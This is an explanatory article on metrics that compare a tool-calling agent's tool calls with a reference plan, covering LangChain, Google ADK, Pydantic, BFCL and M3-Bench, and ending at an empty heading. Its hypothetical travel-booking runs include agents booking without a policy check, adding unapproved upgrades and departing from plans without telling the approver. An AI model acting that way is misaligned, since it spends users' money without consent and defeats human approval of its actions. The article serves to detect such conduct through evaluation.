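# Trajectory-matching metrics for tool-calling agents

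## Tool calls, plans and what a run is compared with

A tool-calling agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that acts through other software as well as writing text. Developers give the model a set of tools, such as a flight search or a payment service, and let it work in a loop. In this loop, the model observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks the outcome (Xu, 2026, *AI Agent Systems*). Such an agent can look up a customer's purchase history, but it can also email a colleague or complete a financial transaction (OpenTelemetry, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*).

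People who build or rely on agents care about the path an agent takes as well as its final answer. An agent that truthfully reports "I have booked your flight" may have booked it twice. A trajectory-matching metric checks the path by comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference, which is a list of calls that somebody expected, and produces a verdict or a number. The number's meaning depends a good deal on who wrote the reference.

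### What a call contains and how a run is logged

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a question about the weather in Paris as an example. The developer sends the model the question and a description of a tool, get_weather, that takes a location. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments (the inputs, here the location "Paris"). The developer's application runs the tool and sends the result, 25 degrees, back to the model, which then either writes its answer or makes more tool calls.

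Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a similar exchange in its raw form. The request has an identifier, a name (get_weather) and an input (San Francisco, in celsius). The result repeats the identifier, so software can pair the two, and holds the content "15 degrees". It can also carry an error flag, which matters when counting calls because Anthropic's model retries two or three times before stopping if it omits a required argument and gets an error back. A run can therefore contain more calls than its plan, even though the agent did not depart from the plan in any way a user would care about.

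Calls also do not always have a set order. A single response from one of OpenAI's models may contain several calls. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, likewise describes steps that contain unordered sets of calls. Listing such calls one after another gives them an order that the agent did not choose.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides a common format for the log. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend one record, or "span", for each execution of a tool. The span can hold the tool's name, the call's identifier, the arguments and the result. Arguments and results may contain sensitive information, so the span includes them only if developers switch them on. An evaluator working from a default log may therefore know that an agent booked a flight but not for which day.

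A run is the sequence of tool calls an agent made on one task, each with its name and (if the log has them) its arguments. This leaves out whatever the agent wrote to the user and whatever the tools returned. *AuditKIT* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, points out that a trace of calls does not show that the agent used the results. An agent could check a travel policy, learn that the trip breaks the rules and book it anyway. Its calls would look the same as those of an agent that checked and got approval.

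### Gold trajectories, instructed plans and declared plans

A reference is the sequence, or set of sequences, that an evaluator compares a run with. The reference comes from the evaluator, the person who instructs the agent, or the agent itself.

A gold trajectory is a reference that the evaluator wrote or checked and takes to be a correct solution. *Why evaluate agents*, in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) documentation, calls the expected trajectory "the ground truth". A Google tutorial, *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, compares a set of such references to an answer key. For a customer who wants a refund, the key lists three calls in sequence: check the order, verify that it is eligible, and refund the transaction. Instead of writing a reference by hand, a developer can talk to the agent in Google's web interface, save the conversation as a test case and edit it afterwards, so a gold trajectory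 may be a past run that somebody looked at and approved.

That approval can be mistaken, or too narrow. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. The causes included wrong answer keys and "trajectory lock-in", the paper's term for requiring one route too rigidly. Two of the four families use a language model as the grader and fail in other ways, so the 18.5% is not an error rate for gold trajectories specifically. But it is high enough that a mismatch with the answer key should not, by itself, be enough to fail a run.

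A task often has more than one good route. *EnvFactory* (2026), a project that trains tool-using agents in synthetic environments, gives the example of independent, read-only lookups, which an agent can make in any order. An agent can also choose different values for a parameter such as the maximum number of search results and be equally right. *AuditKIT* lets a reference list several valid routes and scores the run against one chosen after looking at the run. Its own paper describes the resulting score as optimistic.

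An instructed plan is a list of steps that someone other than the agent wrote and gave to it, usually in its prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) study a coding agent whose standing instructions are to find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. They call the plan only "advisory" because no software stops the agent from skipping a step. They note that actions beyond the plan are not necessarily bad, though they can distract the agent. But in one of their examples, the agent went straight from reading files to patching and submitted a patch that did not fix the bug.

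The steps in that plan are phases of work, and one phase can take many tool calls. To compare a run with such a plan, an evaluator first needs a rule that assigns each call to a phase. A gold trajectory usually needs no such rule, because its author wrote it in the same terms as the log.

A declared plan is a list of steps that the agent itself wrote before acting. In one set-up in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a plan for the task, and the plan then goes into the context of a general-purpose agent loop running on the same model. Nothing forces the agent to follow it. In another set-up, the agent executes one step, looks at the outcome and revises the remaining steps if necessary. A declared plan can therefore have several versions, and the evaluator must decide whether to compare the run with the plan as the user first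 saw it or with the latest revision.

An agent may also follow its declared plan strictly and still not solve the user's problem, so Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score the quality of a plan separately from adherence to it. The main attraction of declared plans is oversight. Xu recommends separating the planner from the part of the system that executes the plan, partly so that people can approve high-impact steps before they happen. This approval is of little use if the agent then departs from the plan.

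The same mismatch therefore means different things depending on the reference. When a run departs from a gold trajectory, the evaluator presumes an error unless there is evidence otherwise, because the reference is supposed to be a correct solution. When a run departs from a declared plan, the evaluator has no such reason to presume an error. The agent may have made an error, sensibly changed course because the plan was poor or a tool returned something unexpected, or taken an action that it did not disclose to the person who approved the plan. The sequence of calls can be identical in all three cases. Because the agent wrote the plan, it also had some influence over what counts as a departure.

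### One plan and seven imperfect runs

A small fixed example makes it possible to compare metrics with one another. A user asks an agent to book a flight for a work trip on 12 May. The agent proposes four steps, and the user approves them:

1. search_flights (S) finds the available flights.
2. check_policy (C) looks up the employer's travel rules.
3. book_flight (B) books a seat for 12 May.
4. send_receipt (R) sends the receipt.

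With one letter per call, the plan is S C B R. It is a declared plan, but the same four calls would be an instructed plan if the employer had put them in the agent's prompt, or a gold trajectory if a tester had recorded them as the right answer. A run would get the same score under any given metric in all three cases.

Each of the seven runs below departs from the plan in one way.

| Run | Calls | What the agent did | Why it could matter to the user |
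|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | Added a seat upgrade (X) that was not in the plan | The user may pay for something they never approved |
| Skipped call | S B R | Booked without checking the policy | The employer may refuse to pay for the trip |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | Booked first and checked the policy afterwards | The check comes too late to prevent a booking that breaks the rules |
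| Repeated call | S C B B R | Made two bookings | The user pays for two tickets |
| Changed argument | S C B R | Booked for 13 May | The user has a ticket for the wrong day |
| Substituted call | S C H R | Held a seat (H) and did not book it | The hold may lapse and leave the user without a ticket |
| Early stop | S C | Stopped after the policy check | The user has no flight and may not know it |

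The changed-argument run has the same letters as the plan and differs only in the date in the third call. An evaluator whose log omits arguments could not tell the two apart.

Several of the runs may have an innocent explanation that the letters do not record. If the policy check returned "this trip needs a manager's approval", most users would want the agent to stop there, or to hold a seat while they asked the manager. Perhaps the last seat on 12 May sold while the agent was checking the policy, and 13 May was the next best option, though ideally the agent would have asked the user first. The seat upgrade might have been free.

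Other runs are harder to excuse. In the repeated-call run, both bookings went through, so the second call was not a retry after an error. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes a similar problem, in which an agent correctly fills a tank with 20 units but then adds another 10. The run contains the right call but ends in the wrong state. The swapped run also involves a common kind of dependency. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* is a guide to one of the packages that turn such comparisons into named pass-or-fail rules. Its example of a sequence that a developer may want to enforce is a policy lookup before an authorisation.

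### Precision and coverage

Many of the metrics use two ratios, precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the run's calls that are in the reference. Coverage is the share of the reference's calls that are in the run. Much of the literature, including Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, calls this second ratio "recall".

The extra-call run, S C X B R, has five calls. Four of them (S, C, B and R) are in the plan, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.8. All four of the plan's calls are in the run, so its coverage is 4/4, or 1. Unplanned calls lower precision, and missing calls lower coverage. Evaluators tend to want both measures because an agent could raise coverage by calling every tool it has, or keep precision at 1 by making a single planned call and stopping.

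The definitions leave one thing open, namely how to count repeats. Google Cloud computes precision by counting how many actions in the run "also appear in the reference trajectory". Read literally, this gives full credit to a second copy of a planned call, since that copy appears in the reference just as much as the first one does. *AuditKIT* pairs calls one to one instead. Once a call in the reference has a partner, no other call in the run can claim it, and a surplus copy counts against precision. With M for the set of pairs:

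- precision = |M| / number of calls in the run
- coverage = |M| / number of calls in the reference

One-to-one pairing can undercount matches when a call could match more than one partner. Suppose the reference contains two searches, one for flights on 12 May and one for morning flights on 12 May, and a call matches if it includes every argument in the reference entry, with extra arguments allowed. The agent makes both searches but starts with the morning one. A program that takes the first fit would pair the morning search with the general entry, then find that the agent's general search does not match the morning entry. It would report one match when two are possible. *AuditKIT* avoids this by looking for the pairing with the most matches.

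Neither ratio depends on the order of the calls, and both weigh every call equally. The extra-call run would have a precision of 0.8 whether X were an expensive upgrade or a second weather check for the destination city.

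## Five pass-or-fail matching rules in LangChain's AgentEvals and similar tools

Precision and coverage are fractions, but a developer who has just changed an agent's prompt often wants a test that the agent's run either passes or fails. AgentEvals, an open-source package from LangChain (a company that makes software for building agents), offers four such tests, called strict, unordered, subset and superset. Google's ADK has three, two of which largely overlap with LangChain's, so there are five distinct rules. They give conflicting results on five of the seven imperfect runs.

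### The four modes in AgentEvals

A developer gives AgentEvals the messages from a run, the messages from a reference and the name of a mode. The package compares the messages using ordinary code rather than a language model, so the test is quick and always gives the same result for the same run. In the examples on *AgentEvals*, the package's page on the public Python Package Index (PyPI), the output contains the name of the test, a score of true or false, and a comment. The comment is empty in these examples even when the run fails, so a developer who gets "false" has to find the mismatched call by hand.

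Strict mode is the most demanding rule. LangChain's *Agent Evals* defines it as an exact match of "message structure" and of tool calls in the same order. A message is one entry in the conversation log, such as the user's request, a reply from the agent (which can contain tool calls) or a tool's result. In effect, strict mode compares who sent each message and which tool calls it contains, so the wording may vary.

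This can fail a run that made exactly the right calls. Suppose the agent searches for flights and checks the policy in a single message in the reference, but in two consecutive messages in the run. Both sequences of calls are S C B R, but the messages differ, so the run fails by LangChain's definition. The LangChain library for the Elixir programming language avoids this problem. HexDocs' *Evaluating Agent Behavior* describes its strict mode as comparing only the calls, their order and their number.

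Unordered mode accepts tool calls in any order. LangChain's table of modes also lists the same message structure as a requirement, but the package's example on PyPI contradicts this. In that example, the agent looks up the weather and local events in separate messages, and its six-message run passes against a five-message reference that puts both lookups in one. LangChain's longer guide describes the mode only as the same tool calls in any order, which fits the example. Message structure therefore seems to matter only in strict mode.

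Subset and superset modes each check half of what unordered mode checks. A run passes subset mode if every call it makes is in the reference. It passes superset mode if it makes every call in the reference, even if it also makes others. In the example on PyPI, the agent consults two weather services and the reference lists only one of them, so the run passes superset mode but would fail subset mode.

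Whether repeated calls count is harder to establish, though the evidence is fairly good for unordered mode. GitHub's *AgentEvals*, a copy of the package with older instructions, requires "the same number of tool calls in any order", and HexDocs gives "same count" for the Elixir version. A run with two bookings should therefore fail against a reference with one. In superset mode, the second booking is a permitted extra.

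Subset mode is the one mode whose treatment of repeated calls is unclear. LangChain's guide requires the run to include "only tool calls that appear in the reference". Read loosely, that allows a second booking, just as Google Cloud's definition of precision would give it credit. The older instructions on GitHub show one weather call passing as a subset of two, but it would pass whether or not the package counted repeats. A developer who wants subset mode to catch double bookings can test this first with a reference that has one booking and a run that has two.

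The rules for comparing arguments have changed between versions. In the older instructions on GitHub, strict mode allows the arguments to differ as long as the tools are the same. The newer version on PyPI requires identical arguments by default, though developers can loosen this. The booking for 13 May would pass under the old rule but fail under the new one. Upgrading the package could therefore make a team's tests fail even if the agent hasn't changed.

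### The in-order rule

None of LangChain's four modes checks the order of calls while allowing extra ones. Google's ADK has a rule that does. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* describe three match types:

- EXACT, the default, requires the expected calls in the expected order, with none extra or missing. It compares lists of calls, so the grouping of calls into messages should make no difference.
- IN_ORDER requires all the expected calls in the expected order but lets other calls come in between.
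- ANY_ORDER requires all the expected calls in any order and also allows others, which makes it LangChain's superset mode under another name.

Google Cloud's evaluation service has the same three rules.

A program can check for an in-order match in one pass through the run. The code in Docs.rs' *rs-adk 0.5.0*, an ADK package for the programming language Rust, starts with a pointer on the first call in the reference. It reads the run from the start and moves the pointer forward by one each time the current call equals the one at the pointer. The run is an in-order match if the pointer gets past the last reference call. On the extra-call run, S C X B R, the pointer advances at every call except X, so the run matches. On the swapped run, S B C R, the pointer advances only at S and C, so the run fails because no booking follows the policy check.

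ADK applies the chosen rule separately to each "invocation", which is roughly one user request and everything the agent does in response. Each invocation scores 1 or 0, and the conversation's score is the average. The developer sets the lowest average that counts as a pass. If the agent mishandles one of five requests, the conversation scores 0.8 and passes at a threshold of 0.8, even if that request was the only one that involved a payment. With a single request, the score can only be 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is no more lenient than a threshold of 1. An example in *Google ADK*, a guide to using ADK's scorers in the evaluation tool MLflow, uses a threshold of 0.5.

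Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, also has exact, in-order and any-order scorers, but a language model judge sets the final score by following written criteria. The judge can use the three scorers as helper tools. One sample set of criteria gives 1.0 for the correct sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order, and 0.0 for wrong tools or missing steps. A judge that followed it would give the swapped run 0.5. The judge can consider context that a fixed rule ignores, but it isn't guaranteed to give the same score each time.

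### The rules as conditions, and how they are related

Let the run be the sequence r₁, r₂, …, rₙ and the reference p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. For any call t, let run(t) and ref(t) be the number of times t occurs in the run and in the reference. The five rules are:

- Exact: n = m, and rᵢ = pᵢ for every i.
- In-order: the run has positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₘ at which the calls are p₁, p₂, …, pₘ.
- Unordered: run(t) = ref(t) for every t.
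- Subset: run(t) ≤ ref(t) for every t.
- Superset: run(t) ≥ ref(t) for every t.

The last three rules compare multisets, collections in which order does not matter but the number of copies does. LangChain's strict mode is the exact rule plus the condition on messages. A version of subset matching that ignored repeats would require only that any call with run(t) > 0 also has ref(t) > 0.

A run that passes exact match also passes the other four rules. A run that passes in-order match also passes superset match, because it contains every reference call. Passing unordered match is equivalent to passing both subset and superset match. A run can pass in-order match but fail unordered match, as the run with the extra call does, or pass unordered match but fail in-order match, as the run with the swapped calls does.

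A run that passes both in-order and subset matching, two of the lenient rules, also passes exact matching, the strictest rule. In-order matching requires all m reference calls in the right order, and subset matching allows no other calls, so n = m and the run is identical to the reference. This holds only if subset matching counts repeats. Otherwise, the double booking S C B B R would pass both rules without being an exact match.

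The definitions also give odd results for empty lists. An agent that makes no calls passes subset match against any reference, and if the reference is empty, every run passes in-order and superset match. This matters when the agent should make no calls, for instance because it should refuse the request. A refusal test that uses the in-order rule could pass an agent that booked a flight it should have refused to book, unless the software handles the empty reference separately.

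### Verdicts on the seven runs

The table below applies the rules to the seven runs by tool name alone, against the plan S C B R, and counts repeats.

| Run | Calls | Exact | In-order | Unordered | Subset | Superset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Skipped call | S B R | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
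| Repeated call | S C B B R | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Changed argument | S C B R | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Substituted call | S C H R | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Early stop | S C | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The exact rule fails every run whose tool names differ from the plan's, so it would also fail a run that only added a second weather check. Each of the other rules passes some runs that a user could reasonably object to. In-order match passes the unapproved seat upgrade and the double booking, the two runs in which the user may pay more than they agreed to. Subset match passes an agent that books without checking the policy and an agent that gives up before booking anything. Unordered, subset and superset match all accept a policy check that comes after the booking.

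The changed-argument run passes every rule here, but it would fail every rule if arguments were compared too. The booking for 12 May would be missing from the run and the booking for 13 May would not be in the reference, so the verdicts would match those for the substituted call.

An evaluator can learn more by running several rules than by running just one. A run that passes superset but fails subset contains every planned call plus at least one extra. A run that passes subset but fails superset is missing a planned call, and a run that fails both is missing a planned call and has an extra one. If a run passes both but fails the exact rule, it has the right calls in the wrong order. These patterns partly make up for the empty comment field in AgentEvals. An evaluator still can't use them to distinguish a seat upgrade from a double booking, or a skipped policy check from an early stop, because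 the two cases in each pair have identical rows in the table.

### The same names for different rules

The names of these rules are not standard. The clearest conflict is between LangChain and Future AGI, a platform for evaluating AI systems. In Future AGI's *Trajectory Match*, subset mode checks that every action in the reference appears in the run, which LangChain calls superset. Superset mode checks that every action in the run appears in the reference, which LangChain calls subset. Both usages are reasonable, since LangChain's names describe the run relative to the reference and Future AGI's describe the reference relative to the run.

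Suppose a team uses LangChain's subset mode to check that an agent stays within its approved tools, then moves its tests to Future AGI without changing the setting. The new tests accept the seat upgrade that the old ones caught. They also start to reject runs that stop early, so the team might well conclude that the agent has become less reliable.

Future AGI's other two modes also differ from LangChain's. Its strict mode scores how much of the start of the run matches the reference, instead of giving a pass or fail. Its unordered mode computes the Jaccard overlap between the run and the reference, which is the number of distinct actions they share divided by the number of distinct actions in either. Repeats don't count, so the double booking gets a perfect 1, whereas LangChain's unordered mode should fail it.

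Pydantic, which makes software tools for Python developers, uses the names exact, in_order and any_order. Its exact rule is the usual one, but Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* defines the other two as scores between 0 and 1. The in_order score depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the run and the reference, which is the longest sequence you can get from both by deleting items without rearranging the rest. For the swapped run S B C R and the plan S C B R, the LCS has length 3 and can be either S B R or S C R.

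The standard way to find the length is to fill in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i calls in the run and the first j calls in the reference, with L(i, 0) = L(0, j) = 0. Then:

- if rᵢ = pⱼ, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1
- otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1)

The last entry, L(n, m), is the length for the full sequences. Call it L. Pydantic takes L/n as precision and L/m as coverage, and combines them into their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score. This simplifies to 2L/(n + m). The any_order score uses the same formula, except that in place of L it has the number of calls the two multisets have in common. The seven runs score as follows:

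| Run | Calls | Pydantic in_order | Pydantic any_order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Skipped call | S B R | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Changed argument | S C B R | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Substituted call | S C H R | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Early stop | S C | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The in_order score is higher when the agent skips the policy check (0.86) than when it does the check late (0.75). The LCS has length 3 in both runs, but skipping the check makes the run shorter, so a larger share of it matches. With a pass mark of 0.8, an agent that never checked the policy would pass, while one that checked it too late would fail. The user may prefer the late check, since it reveals the problem when there might still be time to cancel.

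L can never be larger than n or m, so 2L/(n + m) equals 1 only when L = n = m, which means the run and the reference are identical. A threshold of 1 on Pydantic's in_order score therefore requires an exact match, while the same threshold on ADK's IN_ORDER allows any number of extra calls. Moving a test between the two frameworks can therefore change what it checks. The "Exact" rule in the Rust package mentioned above, by contrast, can give a nonzero score to sequences that differ. The code on Docs.rs shows that it divides the length of the LCS by the length of the longer sequence, so the seat-upgrade run and the double-booking run both get 4/5, or 0.8.

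Two frameworks that apply the same formula may apply it to different lists of calls. By default, Pydantic's trajectory score leaves out attempts that ended in an error, so a retry after a failed booking does not lower it. The score includes calls by any sub-agents. It cannot include tools that run on a model provider's servers, such as OpenAI's file search, because the developer's own log does not record them. It also never includes a call that is waiting for human approval. If the agent searches, checks the policy and then waits for the user to confirm the booking, the list is S C, the same as in the early stop, so this cautious agent would get the lowest score in the table.

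### What the makers recommend, and some finer rules

LangChain recommends strict mode for enforcing a sequence, such as a policy lookup before an authorisation. Superset mode checks that an agent used a few key tools. LangChain suggests subset mode to check efficiency, since it fails an agent that makes unnecessary calls. But an agent can also pass subset mode by doing too little, as the early stop shows, so this mode needs a separate check that the task got done.

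Unordered mode is meant for gathering information, and it suits that use because the order of the lookups rarely matters. However, one of the examples given for it is a poor fit. The PyPI page describes an agent that retrieves the company policy at any point before it authorises spending on a pizza party. If the authorisation is a tool call, unordered mode does not check that the agent retrieved the policy first. An agent could authorise the spending, read the policy afterwards and still pass, as the swapped run does.

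Google's ADK documentation similarly suggests EXACT when any deviation is a failure, IN_ORDER when key actions must come in a certain order, and ANY_ORDER when order is unimportant, as when an agent issues five search queries. The *adk eval guide* on skills.sh, a site for sharing agent instructions, suggests IN_ORDER or ANY_ORDER instead of EXACT because language models often make tool calls nobody asked for, such as running a web search after saving a user's preferences, and the extra call makes an EXACT test fail.

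This remedy works well if the reference is a gold trajectory and the extra calls are harmless lookups. It is less suitable when the reference is a plan that a user approved, because the user did not approve the extra calls. ADK reports the number of tool calls for every test, so a developer could notice that a four-step plan took five calls, but this count never causes a test to fail.

In-order match has a less obvious weakness that none of the seven runs shows. An agent might book a flight, then search, check the policy, book again and send the receipt (B S C B R). This run passes because it contains the plan S C B R in the right order. The in-order rule treats the first booking as an extra call, even though the rule was supposed to prevent unchecked bookings. An in-order match guarantees only that some booking came after a policy check, not that every booking did.

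In *Solving "Silent Failures" with a Causal Precedence Evaluator for Agent Trajectories*, a LangChain forum user proposes a more direct approach, which checks a list of required tools together with precedence rules stating that one tool must come before another. For the travel plan, the developer could require all four tools and rule out any booking before the first policy check. These requirements reject both B S C B R and the swapped run but accept C S B R, in which the agent reads the policy before searching for flights. This order is harmless and arguably better, but the exact and in-order rules both reject it. Precedence rules take more work because someone has to decide which parts of the order matter, and they still allow a second booking after the check.

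Matching rules also need to distinguish harmful extra calls from harmless ones. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator*, part of a testing framework for app developers, supports lists of disallowed tools alongside ordered and unordered expectations. A developer who anticipated the seat upgrade could disallow it while still letting the agent check the weather twice. The evaluator also supports "group steps", which presumably allow a set of calls in any order at one point in a longer sequence. It returns both a strict verdict and a percentage from the same comparison.

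Neither a ban nor a precedence rule would catch the double booking, since booking a flight is part of the plan. The developer could limit the number of calls, which Pydantic offers as a separate test. A limit of four, combined with ADK's in-order rule, would fail the double booking, but it would also fail every other extra call, because a four-call run that contains all four planned calls in order is an exact match. A limit of five would allow one extra call, which could be a second weather check or a second ticket. To allow the weather check but not the ticket, the developer needs a limit on book_flight specifically. Pydantic's ToolCorrectness test comes close because it counts repeats. With its default settings, it fails a run with two bookings when the reference lists one, but it also fails any run that calls a tool not on the list. The option that permits extra calls would also permit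 the second booking.

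## Deciding when two calls are the same: argument matching in BFCL and M3-Bench

Every metric that compares a run with a reference depends on a rule for when two calls are equal. The changed-argument run matches the plan exactly when only tool names are compared. If the dates must match too, only three of its four calls match, so its precision and coverage both fall from 1 to 0.75.

Tool names are easy to compare because the agent picks them from a fixed list. Arguments are harder because the agent can write the same date as "12 May" or "2026-05-12". Some arguments also matter more than others. A wrong date can ruin a trip, but asking for 20 search results instead of 10 probably changes nothing.

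### BFCL's structural check

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models can turn a request into the right tool calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say the field had no standard benchmark before BFCL partly because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid. To address this, they compare the structure of calls rather than their raw text.

A program first turns the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code as a hierarchy with the function at the top and its parameters and their values below. The tree leaves out punctuation and whitespace, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, explains, so differences in spacing don't matter. The program then checks four things:

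1. The function has the expected name.
2. The call includes all the required parameters.
3. Each value has the right data type, such as a number or a piece of text.
4. Each value is on a list of accepted values.

*Hammer* (2024), a paper on small tool-calling models, describes the first three checks. The lists of accepted values appear in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the AuditKIT toolkit.

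These lists let BFCL accept different wordings without asking a language model to judge them. In an example from NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark, a user asks for a table for 2 at 7pm, and the expected call has the arguments 2 and "7pm". A call with "19:00" is equally correct, but it passes only if the answer key lists that format. The check will therefore tend to fail correct calls that nobody anticipated. It rarely passes a wrong call, and it fails the booking for 13 May unless that date is on the list.

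The order of items in a list within a call also matters, according to *Reasoning through Exploration*. A booking for Ana and Ben would not match one for Ben and Ana, even though the airline would issue the same two tickets.

When a question needs several calls, the model gets credit only if all of them are right. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, restates BFCL-style rules as instructions for a language model judge. In its example, a user asks for the weather in London, Paris and Tokyo, and a model that looks up only two of the cities scores 0.

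Arora and colleagues compared scoring individual calls with scoring the whole set of calls. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 100 BFCL questions that needed several independent calls. The smaller model had an F1 score of 0.905 on individual calls but got the whole set right on only 80% of questions. The larger model had a slightly lower F1 score, 0.897, but got the whole set right on 81%. The differences between the models are too small to show which is better, but they show that the two scoring methods can rank models differently.

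The main advantage of a fixed check is that it gives the same result every time. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares formats for presenting tools to models, describes BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because the check avoids the cost and variance of a language model judge.

### Argument modes in AgentEvals

BFCL needs an answer key with a list of accepted values for each argument. AgentEvals instead lets the developer choose how strictly to compare arguments. Its page on PyPI lists four modes:

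- Exact, the default, requires the same arguments with the same values.
- Ignore treats any two calls to the same tool as equal.
- Subset requires every argument in the agent's call to be in the reference call too.
- Superset requires every argument in the reference call to be in the agent's call, which may also have others.

The last two share their names with the modes for comparing whole runs, but a developer sets them separately. A test could require the run to contain every planned call but ignore all arguments.

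Tools again use different names for the same rule. AuditKIT and the automation software company UiPath both use "subset" to mean that every reference argument must appear in the agent's call. AgentEvals calls this rule "superset", so a developer who copied "subset" from either of the others into AgentEvals would reverse the test.

For a trip to Lisbon, the plan's booking step might give the destination and the date, or only the destination. The table shows how AgentEvals' modes would treat the agent's booking in each case.

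| Argument mode | Plan says 12 May, agent books 13 May | Plan gives no date, agent books 13 May | Plan gives no date, agent books 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ignore | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Subset | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Superset | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last two columns are identical because none of these modes can distinguish the right day from the wrong one when the plan has no date. Exact and subset reject both bookings because the agent supplied an argument that the plan lacks, while ignore and superset accept both.

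Developers can also override the mode for a particular tool by listing fields that must match exactly or writing their own comparison function. For the travel agent, a sensible override might compare a booking's date and destination and ignore the seat preference.

Developers need to write such functions carefully. The example on PyPI compares only the city names, after converting them to lower case, so "san francisco" equals "San Francisco". If a developer used it for a weather tool that also takes a date, it would accept a call with the wrong date. It would also reject "SF", which a language model judge accepts in another example on the same page.

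Pydantic has a separate test, ArgumentCorrectness, that checks the arguments of one chosen call. In its example, the test checks the order number of the first refund the agent issues. A test that checks only the first refund would not detect a second one for a different order.

### When a call fits more than one entry

Looser rules create another problem because a call may fit several reference entries. In the earlier example with two flight searches, a program that accepted the first fit for each call paired the morning search with the general entry and left the general search unmatched. If the evaluator requires every call to match, the program fails a correct run.

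AuditKIT solves this by finding the pairing with the most matches, called a maximum matching. When the only entry that fits the general search is already taken, the program checks whether the call matched to it can move to another entry. The morning search also fits the morning entry, so it moves there, and both calls have partners. With more calls, one move may require another, and the program keeps going until it reaches a free entry or runs out of options. Arora and colleagues chose this method so that AuditKIT never rejects a correct run merely because it matched a call to the first entry that fit, which is known as a greedy choice.

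A review of several tools' scoring code found that BFCL, AgentEvals and DeepEval, another evaluation library, all pair calls greedily. This is harmless in AgentEvals' default mode, which requires exact equality. If a call equals two reference entries, those entries also equal each other, so it doesn't matter which one the program picks. Greedy pairing can go wrong when a developer switches to a looser mode, or when two expected calls in a BFCL answer key have overlapping accepted values.

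AuditKIT adds the argument rule to the score's name whenever the rule is not the default, so nobody can average a score that ignores arguments with one that compares them. If the log does not record an agent's tool calls, AuditKIT leaves the run unscored instead of treating it as a run with no calls.

### Similarity in place of equality: M3-Bench

The rules so far give a yes or no for each pair of calls, whereas *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores how similar the two calls are. The benchmark has 28 kinds of task and 211 reference trajectories containing 1,337 calls. A language model drafted each reference from an actual run, removing failed and redundant calls, and people then checked it.

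The scoring program compares a run with its reference as follows:

1. It writes each call as a line of text containing the tool's name and its arguments.
2. A sentence encoder, a model that represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers, converts each line into a vector.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of each reference call i and run call j. This number, Sᵢⱼ, is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
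4. It considers only pairs that use the same tool. Each pair costs 1 − Sᵢⱼ if its similarity reaches a "weak" threshold, and a fixed penalty if it does not.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost.
6. The program discards any pair below the weak threshold. The rest form the set of matches, M.

The program then computes coverage and precision from M in the usual way.

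The assignment ignores when each call happened. If an agent books 13 May by mistake and later books 12 May, the correct booking should get the match because it is more similar to the reference. The mistaken booking stays unmatched and lowers precision. Zhou and colleagues wanted this behaviour because agents often correct their own errors. It is more suitable when the error is a failed search than when it is a ticket that somebody has to pay for.

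M3-Bench considers using a language model as the judge but rejects it because such a judge may favour models trained in a similar way to itself, may score a long explanation highly even when the tool calls are wrong, and rarely checks arguments properly. A fixed encoder with a fixed threshold at least gives repeatable results, and an evaluator can inspect each pair of calls.

But similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a date is right. The lines "book_flight Lisbon 12 May" and "book_flight Lisbon 13 May" differ by only one character, so an encoder would probably rate them as very similar, and the changed-argument run would pass all but the strictest thresholds. The correct date in another format, "2026-05-12", could easily score lower than the wrong date in the same format. The method works better for search queries and descriptions, where small changes in wording rarely matter.

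The benchmark's separate Argument Similarity score would not help much, because it averages similarity only over matches that reach a second, "strong" threshold. Matches between the two thresholds count towards coverage but not towards this average, so the score leaves out the matches with the worst arguments.

The published Argument Similarity is probably a model's average similarity multiplied by its coverage, since all 14 models have an Argument Similarity slightly below their coverage. GPT-5, the best model in the test, has an Argument Similarity of 0.583 and a coverage of 0.627. If so, its average similarity would be about 0.93, and its low score would mostly reflect calls it never made rather than wrong arguments.

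### Step Coherence and Order Consistency

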